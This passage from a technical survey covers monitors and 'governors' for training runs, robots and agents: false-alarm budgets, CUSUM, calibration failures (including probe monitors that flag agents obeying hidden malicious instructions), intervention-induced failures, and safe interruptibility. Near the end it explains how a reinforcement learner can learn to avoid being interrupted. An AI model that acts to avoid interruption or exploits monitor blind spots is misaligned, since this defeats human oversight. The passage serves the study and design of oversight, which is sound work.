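so a more sensitive threshold can reduce the benefit even while f stays well below f*. In the first example, suppose one threshold detects 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate and another detects 90% with 15%. The cautious threshold saves 160 GPU-hours per period and wastes 24.5, for a benefit of 135.5. The sensitive one saves 180 and wastes 73.5, for a benefit of 106.5. With these costs, each extra percentage point of false alarms has to bring at least 2.45 more points of detection.

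### A fuller formula for robots

The simple formula treats S and C as fixed, but both depend on when the alarm comes. *RESCUE* takes account of this for robots that attempt a task, fail if they have not finished after 220 steps, and then start again after a reset. A governor can stop an attempt early and reset the robot at once. With the cost of a reset as the unit and c as the cost of one step, the break-even rate is

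f* = p/(1 − p) × dc(T_f − t_d)/(Δ + C_never), where Δ = 1 + c(t_fa − T_s).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail. A failed attempt lasts T_f steps and the correct alarm comes at step t_d, so the numerator is the number of steps saved. The governor saves only those steps and not the reset, which a failed attempt needs anyway.

A false alarm at step t_fa interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded at step T_s. It adds the cost of a reset but saves the cost of the attempt's remaining steps. The robot must then start the task again and complete it, at an average cost of C_never, which includes further failures and resets.

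The experiments used two simulated robot controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They made 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed. The break-even rates come from these attempts, not from the 128,340 branches described in the previous section. The table covers the main test for each controller, in which a monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for too long.

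| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of a correct alarm, out of 220 | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even rate, ideal detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |
| Break-even rate, this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even an ideal detector, which recognises every failure at the very start, stops being worthwhile if its false-alarm rate exceeds 2.0–3.3%, because a reset uses ten times the resources of a typical successful attempt. For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm from the real monitor saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones.

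The researchers tuned the monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of attempts, but its rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of 28% over never intervening. Another monitor, which reads the controller's internal signals, had the same 5% target but reached 26.5%. A designer should therefore compare the break-even rate with the false-alarm rate on new data, not with the target.

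Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not make the monitors worth using. In five of eight cases, the threshold chosen this way on the tuning data produced no alarms on new data. A fixed time limit that stopped any OpenVLA-OFT attempt still running at step 168 did about as well as never intervening, and far better than the monitor in the table. Most successful attempts have finished by then, so the limit interrupts few of them.

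### What makes the budget larger or smaller

As failures become rarer, the break-even false-alarm rate falls almost in proportion. In the GPU-hour example with S = 10,000, reducing p from 2% to 0.2% cuts that rate from 37% to 3.6%. The robot experiments show the same pattern. When the researchers made OpenVLA-OFT less reliable by adding noise to its movements, in three of six tests the monitor that reads internal signals did better than never intervening. Its largest gain came in the test where 34% of attempts failed.

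Late alarms also reduce the number of false alarms that can be tolerated, because they leave less to save. For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at step 133 of 220 comes after 60% of the possible saving is lost. In training, a late alarm can also mean a longer rollback.

A designer who can't improve the monitor can still reduce the overhead of intervening. Lablup's developers saved a checkpoint every 133.5 minutes for most of the run, although a standard formula gives an interval of 45 minutes and each save took only about 18 seconds. At the shorter interval, a rollback to the latest checkpoint would lose about 22 minutes of training on average and use about 445 GPU-hours in total instead of 735. That would raise the break-even rate by nearly two-thirds. For the robots, replacing the reset with a short recovery movement cut the overhead of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, though no monitor became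 clearly better than never intervening in the two main tests.

The more damage failures do, the more false alarms are acceptable, so leaving damage out can change whether a monitor appears worth using. All 262 robot failures were attempts that ran out of time, so the calculation assumes that a failure breaks nothing. If each OpenVLA-OFT failure also did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and a correct alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise from 1.01% to about 7.2%, almost exactly the monitor's actual rate. *RESCUE* acknowledges that its costs are assumptions and that real hardware may suffer damage that the simulation leaves out.

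### When nobody can estimate the loss

The break-even rate is only as reliable as the estimate of S. If a developer knows only that a failure would waste between 500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the break-even rate in the example could be anywhere from 1.8% to 37%. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate could then either save or waste GPU-hours overall.

The break-even rate is even harder to estimate for rare disasters, because p is uncertain as well. If a failure has never happened in 1,000 comparable periods, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or it could be one in a million. Suppose the loss could be anything from a million to a billion GPU-hours. With d = 90% and C = 500, the break-even rate is 0.18% for the lower failure rate and smaller loss, and more than 500,000% for the higher failure rate and larger loss. The result therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about p and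 the loss. A break-even rate above 100% means that intervening in every period would be better than never intervening.

An average can also mislead a developer who can afford only one run. A governor that saves resources on average over a thousand runs may still ruin that one, and a failure that bankrupts the project does more harm than the loss of GPU-hours alone. If the harm is irreversible, as it might be with a frontier model, no saving in GPU-hours makes up for it.

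Sometimes it helps to turn the formula round and ask how large the loss must be to justify the governor:

S_min = f(1 − p)C/(pd).

With f = 5%, p = 0.1%, d = 50% and C = 500, S_min is about 50,000 GPU-hours. A developer who can't estimate the loss from a failure may still be confident that it would be larger than that, in which case the false alarms are worth accepting. But the calculation needs a believable p. If a p of one in a million is as plausible as one in a thousand, S_min could be 50 million GPU-hours or 50,000, and the developer has to decide on other grounds.

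## How can a false-alarm budget be kept over a long run?

After choosing an abort budget, a designer still needs an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within it. Monitors usually come with a false-alarm rate per check, and a long run contains many checks. Over 100,000 checks, a rate of 0.01% produces 10 false alarms on average. If the budget allows only one, the rate has to be 0.001%.

### From one check to a whole run

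With a false-alarm rate of p per check, n healthy checks produce np false alarms on average. The chance of getting at least one is a different quantity. If the checks are independent, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a false-alarm rate of p = 0.001% per check and n = 100,000 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 63%. To keep that chance to 5%, a developer needs a rate of about 0.00005% per check.

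Checks in a training run are rarely independent, because whatever disturbs one measurement often disturbs the next. This dependence can bunch false alarms together without changing their average number. For example, ten runs might have ten false alarms in total, all in one run.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten independent checks, and a 64% chance with twenty. Its remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. The designer records the monitor's highest score in each healthy task, then picks a threshold that few of these maxima exceed.

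This takes more data than one might expect. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at the highest score seen in m healthy tasks. If more than a share α of all healthy tasks would exceed that threshold, the chance that none of the m did so is less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate no higher than α, the designer therefore needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α),

which is 59 healthy tasks for a rate of 5%. Applied to single checks at 0.001%, the formula asks for about 300,000 independent healthy checks, three times as many as the whole run contains.

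### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A governor can do better than judge each check separately. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for combining the evidence from successive checks. It works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. At each check, calculate the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is if the learner is failing than if it is healthy. The result is positive when the reading points to failure and negative when it points to health.
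3. Add the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

The reset matters because failures can start at any time. Without it, a long healthy stretch would drive the total far below zero, and a later failure would have to raise it all the way back before the alarm could sound. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) describes CUSUM as one test that restarts each time the total crosses zero.

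Suppose a monitor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 when the learner is healthy and 1 when it is failing. The evidence from a reading x is then x − 0.5. In this invented run, h is 4 and the failure starts at check 6.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
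| Evidence | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at check 10, although no single reading is very unusual. A rule based on one reading at a time would need a threshold of 2.1 or lower to catch this failure, and about 1.8% of healthy readings are above 2.1.

### Average run length and detection delay

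The average run length is the average number of checks before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) also treats it as the average time between false alarms in a monitor that restarts after each one. The exact value is hard to calculate, but *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a simple lower bound of eʰ for CUSUM, where h is the alarm threshold. At h = 4, this guarantees an average of only about 55 checks, and raising that to 100,000 requires an h of about 11.5.

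A higher threshold also delays correct alarms. In the example, a failure adds an average of 0.5 to the total at each check, so an alarm at threshold h takes about 2h checks, which is about 8 checks with h = 4 and 23 with h = 11.5. If the governor checks every 100 updates, a rollback after 23 checks would have to discard 2,300 updates.

The trade-off is still worthwhile because the guaranteed run length grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Making the guaranteed run ten times longer adds fewer than five checks to the delay. Subtle failures take longer to detect. If a failure raises the average reading by only 0.5, each check adds about 0.125 to the CUSUM total, even when the designer has tuned CUSUM for a change of that size, and the delay at h = 11.5 rises to about 92 checks.

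CUSUM can also detect a change in the variance of the readings. In an example from *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024), the average stays the same but the variance quadruples at observation 200. With h = 10, the alarm comes at observation 212, a delay close to the one that the same kind of calculation predicts.

No method has the shortest delay for every time a failure might start. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he therefore considered only methods whose average run length reaches a chosen minimum, and compared them by their worst-case average delay. For CUSUM, the worst case is a failure that starts when the total is at zero.

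Average run length can be a misleading way to state a false-alarm budget. Cao (2026) shows this with a constructed monitor in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. With illustrative numbers, the monitor raises an alarm at the first check 99% of the time and otherwise waits 10 million checks on average. It is useless, even though its average run length is about 100,000 checks. Cao therefore also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks to m/A, where the designer chooses A.

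CUSUM satisfies this stricter condition if h = log A and the assumed distribution of healthy readings is right. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in 100,000 checks to 5% requires A = 2 million, so h is 14.5 and the delay in the example is 29 checks. The delay was 23 checks when the limit was an average of at most about one false alarm. The stronger guarantee seems worth the six extra checks.

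These figures are best cases for a training run. A falling loss has no fixed healthy average, so an average estimated from the first few hundred readings soon goes out of date. Successive readings may also share noise, which makes CUSUM count the same evidence several times. A designer can reduce both problems by measuring the loss against a recent reference and spacing out the checks, but should still treat eʰ as a starting point for calibration, not a guarantee.

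### Alpha spending, with and without an end date

The same problem arises in clinical trials when researchers look at the results before the trial is over. If a treatment has no effect and the researchers test it at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one test gives a false positive is about 14%.

Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983, fixes the total chance of such an error, called alpha, and sets in advance how much of it the researchers may use by each stage of the trial. A common schedule is very strict at first and resembles an older rule by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. With five looks and a total of 5%, the older rule stops the trial at the first look only for a result that chance would produce about 5 times in a million. The limit at the last look is about 4%, because the early looks use little of the total.

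A governor's designer could divide a 5% allowance in the same way. For a run of 100,000 updates, the designer might allot 2% to the first tenth, where the learning rate is still rising and failures seem more likely, and 3% to the rest. The chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run is then at most 5%, even if the checks are related, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each part. Unlike a trial, which usually ends when a result crosses the limit, a training run continues after a rollback, so the designer has to say whether the allowance covers only the first false alarm or later ones too.

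If a run has no fixed end, its false-alarm budget can't be divided according to the run's length. One solution is to use a series of allowances whose sum never exceeds the budget. In an experiment on monitors that adjust themselves after harmless changes, Cao gives the k-th adjustment attempt an error allowance of 1%/(k(k + 1)), so the total is at most 1% however many attempts there are.

With a total false-alarm budget of 5% and stages of 1,000 checks, the first stage would get 2.5% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. A CUSUM that restarts at each stage would need a threshold of 10.6 in the first stage and 19.1 in the hundredth. In the earlier example, this raises the detection delay from about 21 checks to about 38, and the delay keeps growing slowly throughout the run.

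The budget can instead be set as a rate, such as one false alarm per 100,000 checks. The monitor then stays equally sensitive throughout the run, but it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. A rate suits most governors better, because a needless rollback usually wastes hours rather than the whole run. A lifetime limit makes sense when a single false alarm would be disastrous, for instance if it would end a run that nobody could restart.

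### Two monitors out of three

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors often have three sensors for the same hazard and shut down only if at least two of them raise an alarm. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of q and they err independently, the rate for two out of three is

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

The table assumes that each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 90% of failures.

| Rule for intervening | False-alarm rate | Failures detected |
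|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 90% |
| Any of three | 2.97% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Requiring two out of three monitors to agree beats using a single monitor on both counts. Over 100,000 checks, it reduces the expected number of false alarms from 1,000 to about 30. But it may be slower, because the governor has to wait for a second monitor to detect the failure.

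The calculation gives too low a total when the monitors share causes of error. Suppose that a tenth of each monitor's false alarms come from events that set off all three. These events alone give a rate of 0.1%, and coincidences among the remaining false alarms add about 0.024%. The total over 100,000 checks is about 124, four times the figure for independent monitors. The shared events account for 100 of these, so reducing the unrelated false alarms cannot bring the total below 100.

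Monitors of a training run probably share many causes of error. A new mix of data can raise the batch loss, the loss on a fixed probe set and the length of the gradient at once, even if the learner is healthy. Three thresholds on the same loss curve would be worse, since they are nearly the same monitor. Voting helps most when the monitors measure different things, and a designer should count how often they raise false alarms together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

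### Why calibrated thresholds fail in use

Several monitors have missed their false-alarm budgets. RESCUE's robot monitor, for example, exceeded its 5% target on new attempts. The measurements below all come from monitors of agents, robots, machines or deployed models, so they show how budgets fail but not how often they would fail in training.

As with Vasudev and colleagues' critic, a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the one threshold its designer uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tests monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

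Two other monitors in that test had thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. A separate test on office software had only 23 independent healthy cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it performed well.

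Designers can also choose a better monitor by looking only at the false-alarm rates they could accept. In the same work, retraining a refusal monitor for false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, the retrained monitor detected 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% budget did worse.

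Because conditions can change after calibration, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) continually adjusts a robot monitor's threshold towards a 10% false-alarm rate. After each successful attempt, the threshold rises by 0.045 if there was an alarm and falls by 0.005 if there was none, so it settles where one in ten successful attempts causes an alarm. The threshold stays the same after failed attempts, because an alarm during a failure is not false. When the researchers also adjusted it after failures, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

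In simulation, the self-adjusting threshold kept the overall false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9%. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, the rate was between 19% and 37%, depending on the set of tasks. Between 45% and 78% of attempts failed under these conditions, which left few successes for adjusting the threshold. Jadhav and colleagues prove that after 1,000 successes the overall rate must be within about 2 percentage points of the target, but this guarantee allows the rate to be high for part of the run if it is low enough in the rest.

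This method is also hard to use in a governor, because its threshold is set using outcomes that can't be observed once the governor intervenes. To observe them, the governor would have to ignore some alarms on purpose, or test them by branching from a checkpoint.

### When one rejection leads to another

A monitor's decisions can make its later false alarms more likely. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies a monitor for software agents that schedule maintenance. The monitor checks each prediction of an engine's remaining life against recent predictions it accepted. Remaining life should never rise, and should fall by at most one flight cycle per cycle flown. If a prediction departs too far from this pattern, the monitor sends it to a person and leaves it out of its history. When the predictions have shifted for a valid reason, the monitor compares the next ones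 with an outdated history and may reject them too, much as the frozen reference in Or's controller can block a healthy learner.

Ordinary calibration doesn't account for this effect because it scores each prediction as if the monitor had accepted all the earlier ones. On simulated data from 100 jet engines, a version of the monitor with a memory of five predictions and thresholds meant for a 5% false-alarm rate rejected 14.0% of healthy predictions. For the worst-affected tenth of engines, it rejected about a third or more.

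Arunkumar and colleagues fixed this by calibrating on whole engine histories, with the monitor making its own decisions throughout. They multiply the thresholds by the smallest number that satisfies

(L₁ + … + L_m + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 5%,

where m is the number of healthy histories and Lᵢ is the share of predictions that the monitor rejects in history i. The extra 1 stands for an imaginary history in which it rejects everything, which allows for the next engine being worse than any so far. With 50 histories, the average share of rejections can be at most 3.1%. With 19, the monitor may not reject anything during calibration, and with fewer than 19 the method can't certify a 5% rate at all.

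This calibration raised the thresholds by 40–44% and cut the false-alarm rate to 3.4%, but the higher thresholds also missed more real problems. In one set of simulated engines, the share of healthy predictions that a hidden attacker could turn into needless maintenance rose from 7.6% to 12.3%. A version with a longer history of 30 predictions rejected only 2.7% of healthy ones at its original thresholds, probably because a few rejections have less effect in a longer history.

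The guarantee holds on average across engines, not for the worst engine, and only for engines like those used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated on engines with smooth prediction errors and tested on engines that switched between operating conditions, one of ten repetitions exceeded the 5% target, reaching 6.1%.

Calibrating the average run length directly can also miss the target. Cao tuned two monitors on 400 healthy streams to run for 200,000 rounds on average before a false alarm. On 500 new streams, they averaged 153,625 and 191,621. The first shortfall is probably too large to be chance, and would mean 30% more false alarms than the budget allowed. The second could easily be chance.

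### Setting and keeping the budget

A designer can avoid most of these failures by fixing the following before the run starts:

1. The unit of the budget. It might be false alarms per run, per 100,000 updates or per month, or the GPU-hours that they waste. The budget should count interventions, so that three alarms leading to one rollback use it up once. It also needs a rule for alarms that nobody can classify, and the cautious choice is to count them as false.

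2. The healthy runs for calibration. The designer should replay each run from start to finish with the complete governor, including the parts of its memory that depend on its own decisions. Recorded logs are enough only up to the first alarm, because a rollback would have changed everything after it. Few developers have 19 healthy runs of a large model, let alone 59. Smaller models can help them choose between monitors, but probably not set the threshold. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* found a similar limit when it compared detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. Detectors that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but how often they raised alarms did not carry over. For a single large run, the governor could start by recording alarms without acting on them.

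3. A test on fresh runs. The threshold must stay fixed during this test, and a clean result still leaves room for doubt. If 20 fresh runs have no false alarms, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as 14%.

4. The changes that require recalibration. These should include new data, new hardware, a different batch size and any planned change to the learning rate. A change of data, for example, can make fixed thresholds like the K2 Team's unsuitable. Until the governor has enough new readings, it can notify an engineer instead of acting, and keep only a crude limit for obvious collapses.

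5. What happens when the budget is spent. Switching the governor off would leave the run unprotected, and raising the threshold until the alarms stop could hide a real failure. An overspent budget is itself a warning. If a calibrated monitor should raise two false alarms per run and they occur independently, it will raise six or more in only about 1.7% of runs. Either the calibration no longer fits or some of those alarms were correct. The governor should then stop making automatic rollbacks, save a checkpoint and ask an engineer to find out which. If nobody is available, it should pause the run when its crude limit is exceeded.

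## How can interventions themselves do damage?

One intervention can trigger another, although a false-alarm budget counts each as a separate loss. Engineers first met this problem in mechanical governors, where a correction that was too strong or too late made the machine's speed swing more widely than before.

### Oscillation in mechanical governors

Maxwell asked what happens after a small disturbance to a machine that is running steadily. The disturbance can grow or shrink continuously, or it can become a swing back and forth that widens or narrows. Only disturbances that shrink, including narrowing swings, are acceptable. Maxwell remarked that inventors tended to overlook the swings because they thought only about how they meant the governor to act.

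One of his examples was a governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, with adjustable strength. Turning up the strength brought the machine back to its intended speed faster and faster, until the governor began a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell's condition for avoiding this is

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B,

where M and B measure how hard it is to change the rotation of the machine and of the governor's moving part. F is how strongly that part responds to an error in speed, Y is the friction on it, and G is how strongly the brake slows the machine as the part moves. Suppose that M, B and F are all 1. With Y = 0.5, G has to stay below 0.75, but with Y = 1 it can go up to 2. Maxwell's remedy was therefore to add friction, by hanging a weight connected to the governor in a thick liquid.

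A delay causes similar trouble in an even simpler system. Let e(t) be the error at step t, such as the amount by which a machine's speed exceeds the intended value. At each step the governor subtracts k times the error, but its measurement is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1).

Suppose the error is zero until a disturbance sets it to 1 at step 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
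|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Error, k = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

With k = 1.2, the error is already below zero at step 2, but the governor is still correcting for the error of 1 from step 1 and pushes the current error down to −1.4. With this delay, errors die out for k between 0 and 1 and grow for k above 1. Without it, they would die out for any k between 0 and 2, and k = 1.2 would leave only a fifth of the error after one step. Longer delays lower the limit further, so if the measurement is ten steps old, k has to stay below about 0.15.

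Governors of training runs face delays of this kind, because a monitor may need many checks to detect a failure and a new learning rate takes time to affect the loss. Rao and Advani's manager seems to have made this mistake in the run where it had no record of its earlier decisions, since it kept changing settings before the previous changes had taken effect. But a training run doesn't respond as simply as this equation, so a designer can't use the limits on k to decide how strongly to correct a real run.

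### When tightening causes the next failure

Ziegler studied a governor that directly causes failures by intervening and then reacts to them. An agent has to find and summarise a file, but its instructions contain a mistake, such as the wrong file name. The governor has five states, with a strictness g that runs from 0 in normal operation to 0.99. A failed tool call raises g to 0.75. When the governor is strict, it steers the agent towards inspecting the folders and can block attempts to repeat a failed action.

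Ziegler then made strictness costly. Whenever g rises by Δg, one of the agent's tool calls fails with probability

min(1, α(Δg)²),

where α sets the size of the cost. A rise from 0 to 0.75 causes a failure 56% of the time if α = 1, and every time if α = 2. The trouble develops as follows:

1. The agent tries the wrong file name and the call fails.
2. The governor raises its strictness from 0 to 0.75.
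3. The rise makes the agent's next call fail, even if it was the right one.
4. The governor records that call as a failed assumption and blocks the agent from repeating it.
5. The agent proposes the call again and the governor blocks it again. A blocked call never runs, so the record doesn't change, and the blocks can continue until the agent has used up its steps.

The first agent was a simple program that chose actions at random with fixed weights. A "persistent" version kept repeating actions that had failed, while an "impulsive" version chose more erratically. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 16,000 runs, and α is 2 wherever the governor carries a penalty.

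| Condition | Persistent agent | Impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Governor without a cost | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Costly governor | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Costly governor that backs off | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Costly governor that acts at a fixed rate | 0.30 | 0.08 |

For the persistent agent, a governor whose interventions carried a penalty was worse than no governor. Backing off more than doubled the success rate, but the rate was still less than half of what the governor achieved without the penalty.

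The backoff rule keeps a running rate r of the failures that the governor has caused. After each tool call that runs, r falls to 0.7r, and it then rises by 0.3 if the governor caused that call to fail. At each decision the governor acts only with probability

1 − min(1, br),

where b sets how readily it backs off. With b = 3, a first failure raises r to 0.3 and leaves a 10% chance that the governor acts at the next decision. If the governor causes no failures in the next two calls, the chance rises to 37% and then 56%. Meanwhile, the agent has an opportunity to run the action that the governor had been blocking.

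The governor in the last row of the table tests whether acting less often would be enough. It acted on a random 45% of decisions, regardless of its own record, which is about the same share as the governor that backed off (46%). It did much worse than that governor with the persistent agent, so the timing of the backoff evidently mattered as well as the amount.

Ziegler also ran 576 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, as the agent. With the costly governor, success fell from 0.83 at α = 0 to 0.33 at α = 2. Backoff raised it to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.71 for b = 1.5, 3 and 6. The last two differ by two tasks out of 48, which is too few to show which setting is better. With b = 3, the average number of blocked actions per task fell from 7.6 to 0.3.

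The improvement came almost entirely from three of the six tasks, where successes rose from 1 out of 24 to 23 out of 24. On another task they fell from 8 out of 8 to 5 out of 8, which could easily be chance. Ziegler didn't test Gemini without a governor, so we don't know whether backing off was better than switching the governor off.

These experiments show what a disruptive governor can do, but not how common such governors are, because Ziegler imposed the disruption. The disruption rates that Vasudev and colleagues measured are evidence that ordinary interventions can make agents fail, though not that they do so by this mechanism. Ziegler's backoff rule also had data on which failures the governor had caused, whereas a real governor would detect only that a call had failed. Ziegler suggests allowing a limited number of retries or letting the record of a failure expire, neither of which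 requires that data. Either would probably have ended the blocking here, because the failures were temporary.

ConfGuard's runs of rejections have a similar cause, because the monitor's decisions also shape the record it uses for the next one. A comparable loop could arise in training if a governor restored the parameters from a checkpoint but reset Adam's running averages. The first steps would then depend on very few gradients, so the loss might jump and trigger another rollback.

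### Slowing the governor down

A cooldown, during which the governor may not intervene again, gives the last correction time to show up in the measurements. If the delayed governor with k = 1.2 corrects the error only at every second step, the error goes 1, 1, −0.2, −0.2, 0.04, 0.04 instead of swinging more and more widely. But a new failure may begin during the cooldown. If a governor checks every 100 updates and must skip five checks after intervening, a failure that starts just after an intervention can continue for almost 600 updates before the governor may respond. A designer can reduce this risk by letting a crude limit for obvious collapses override the cooldown.

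A governor that tightens and releases at the same threshold can switch back and forth around it. For example, a governor might halve the learning rate when a noise measure exceeds 1.0 and restore it when the measure falls below 1.0. Halving the rate brings the measure down to 0.8, so the governor restores the rate, the measure climbs back to 1.1, and the cycle repeats. A separate, lower threshold for release prevents this. If the governor restores the rate only when the measure falls below 0.7, it waits until the underlying problem has eased. The K2 Team's spike counter also uses a higher threshold for the start of a spike than for its end.

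A designer can create the gap between the thresholds by lowering the release threshold, but this keeps the learning rate down for longer, perhaps long after the problem has gone. The designer can raise the tightening threshold instead, but this delays the intervention when there is a real failure.

Backoff helps when interventions are doing harm, but it leaves the learner unsupervised just after something has gone wrong. Under Ziegler's rule with b = 3, there is a 25% chance that the governor does nothing at the first three decisions after a failure it caused, even if it causes no more failures. This can be a problem, as with the impulsive agent, which succeeded on only 9% of tasks without a governor and wasn't helped by backoff. Ziegler thinks the agent may have performed badly whenever the governor didn't intervene.

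Designers can also make each intervention gentler. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the rules and machinery for stopping things, points out that an escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure riders if someone presses the button needlessly. For non-emergency stops, some escalators have a "glide stop" that brings them to rest within 60 inches. A governor could similarly lower a learning rate over several hundred updates instead of all at once, if the failure is slow enough to allow it.

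### What a learner learns from being stopped

A full rollback leaves no trace in a neural network, but interrupting a reinforcement learner in the middle of a task can affect what it learns. The interruption becomes part of the experience the learner is trained on, so it may learn to avoid being interrupted.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

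Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to leave the rewards and observations alone and temporarily replace the learner's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The probability of each action becomes

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π,

where π is the learner's own policy and π_INT is the one it has to follow when interrupted, such as returning indoors. I is 1 if someone has sent the signal to interrupt and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the signal takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

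Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa's target is r + γQ(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whatever the learner does next. Sarsa uses the action the learner takes next, even if an interruption forces that action.

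Suppose γ is 1. Once the robot is outside, carrying in a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. Walking outside earns no reward itself. Q-learning's target for walking outside is 1 in any weather, because it uses the value of the better action. Sarsa's target is 1 when it is dry and 0 when it rains, so its estimate settles at around 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so Q-learning sends the robot outside and Sarsa keeps it inside.

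Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and report that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible as well. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning for language models, have the same weakness as unmodified Sarsa, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. A simple modification can sometimes fix this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of learners that people can interrupt independently.

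The proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. If the learner were always interrupted at the same point, it would never find out what comes next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ, the probability that an interruption signal takes effect, start below 1 and rise slowly. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 1, about 7% of signals would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but leaves fewer chances to explore. Ignoring some signals may be acceptable when the interruption is only for convenience, but not when a robot is about to roll off a cliff.

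### Human blocking in Atari games

Sometimes a designer wants the learner to learn from being stopped. In an early test, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a learner play Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the learner was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalised the learner. A neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

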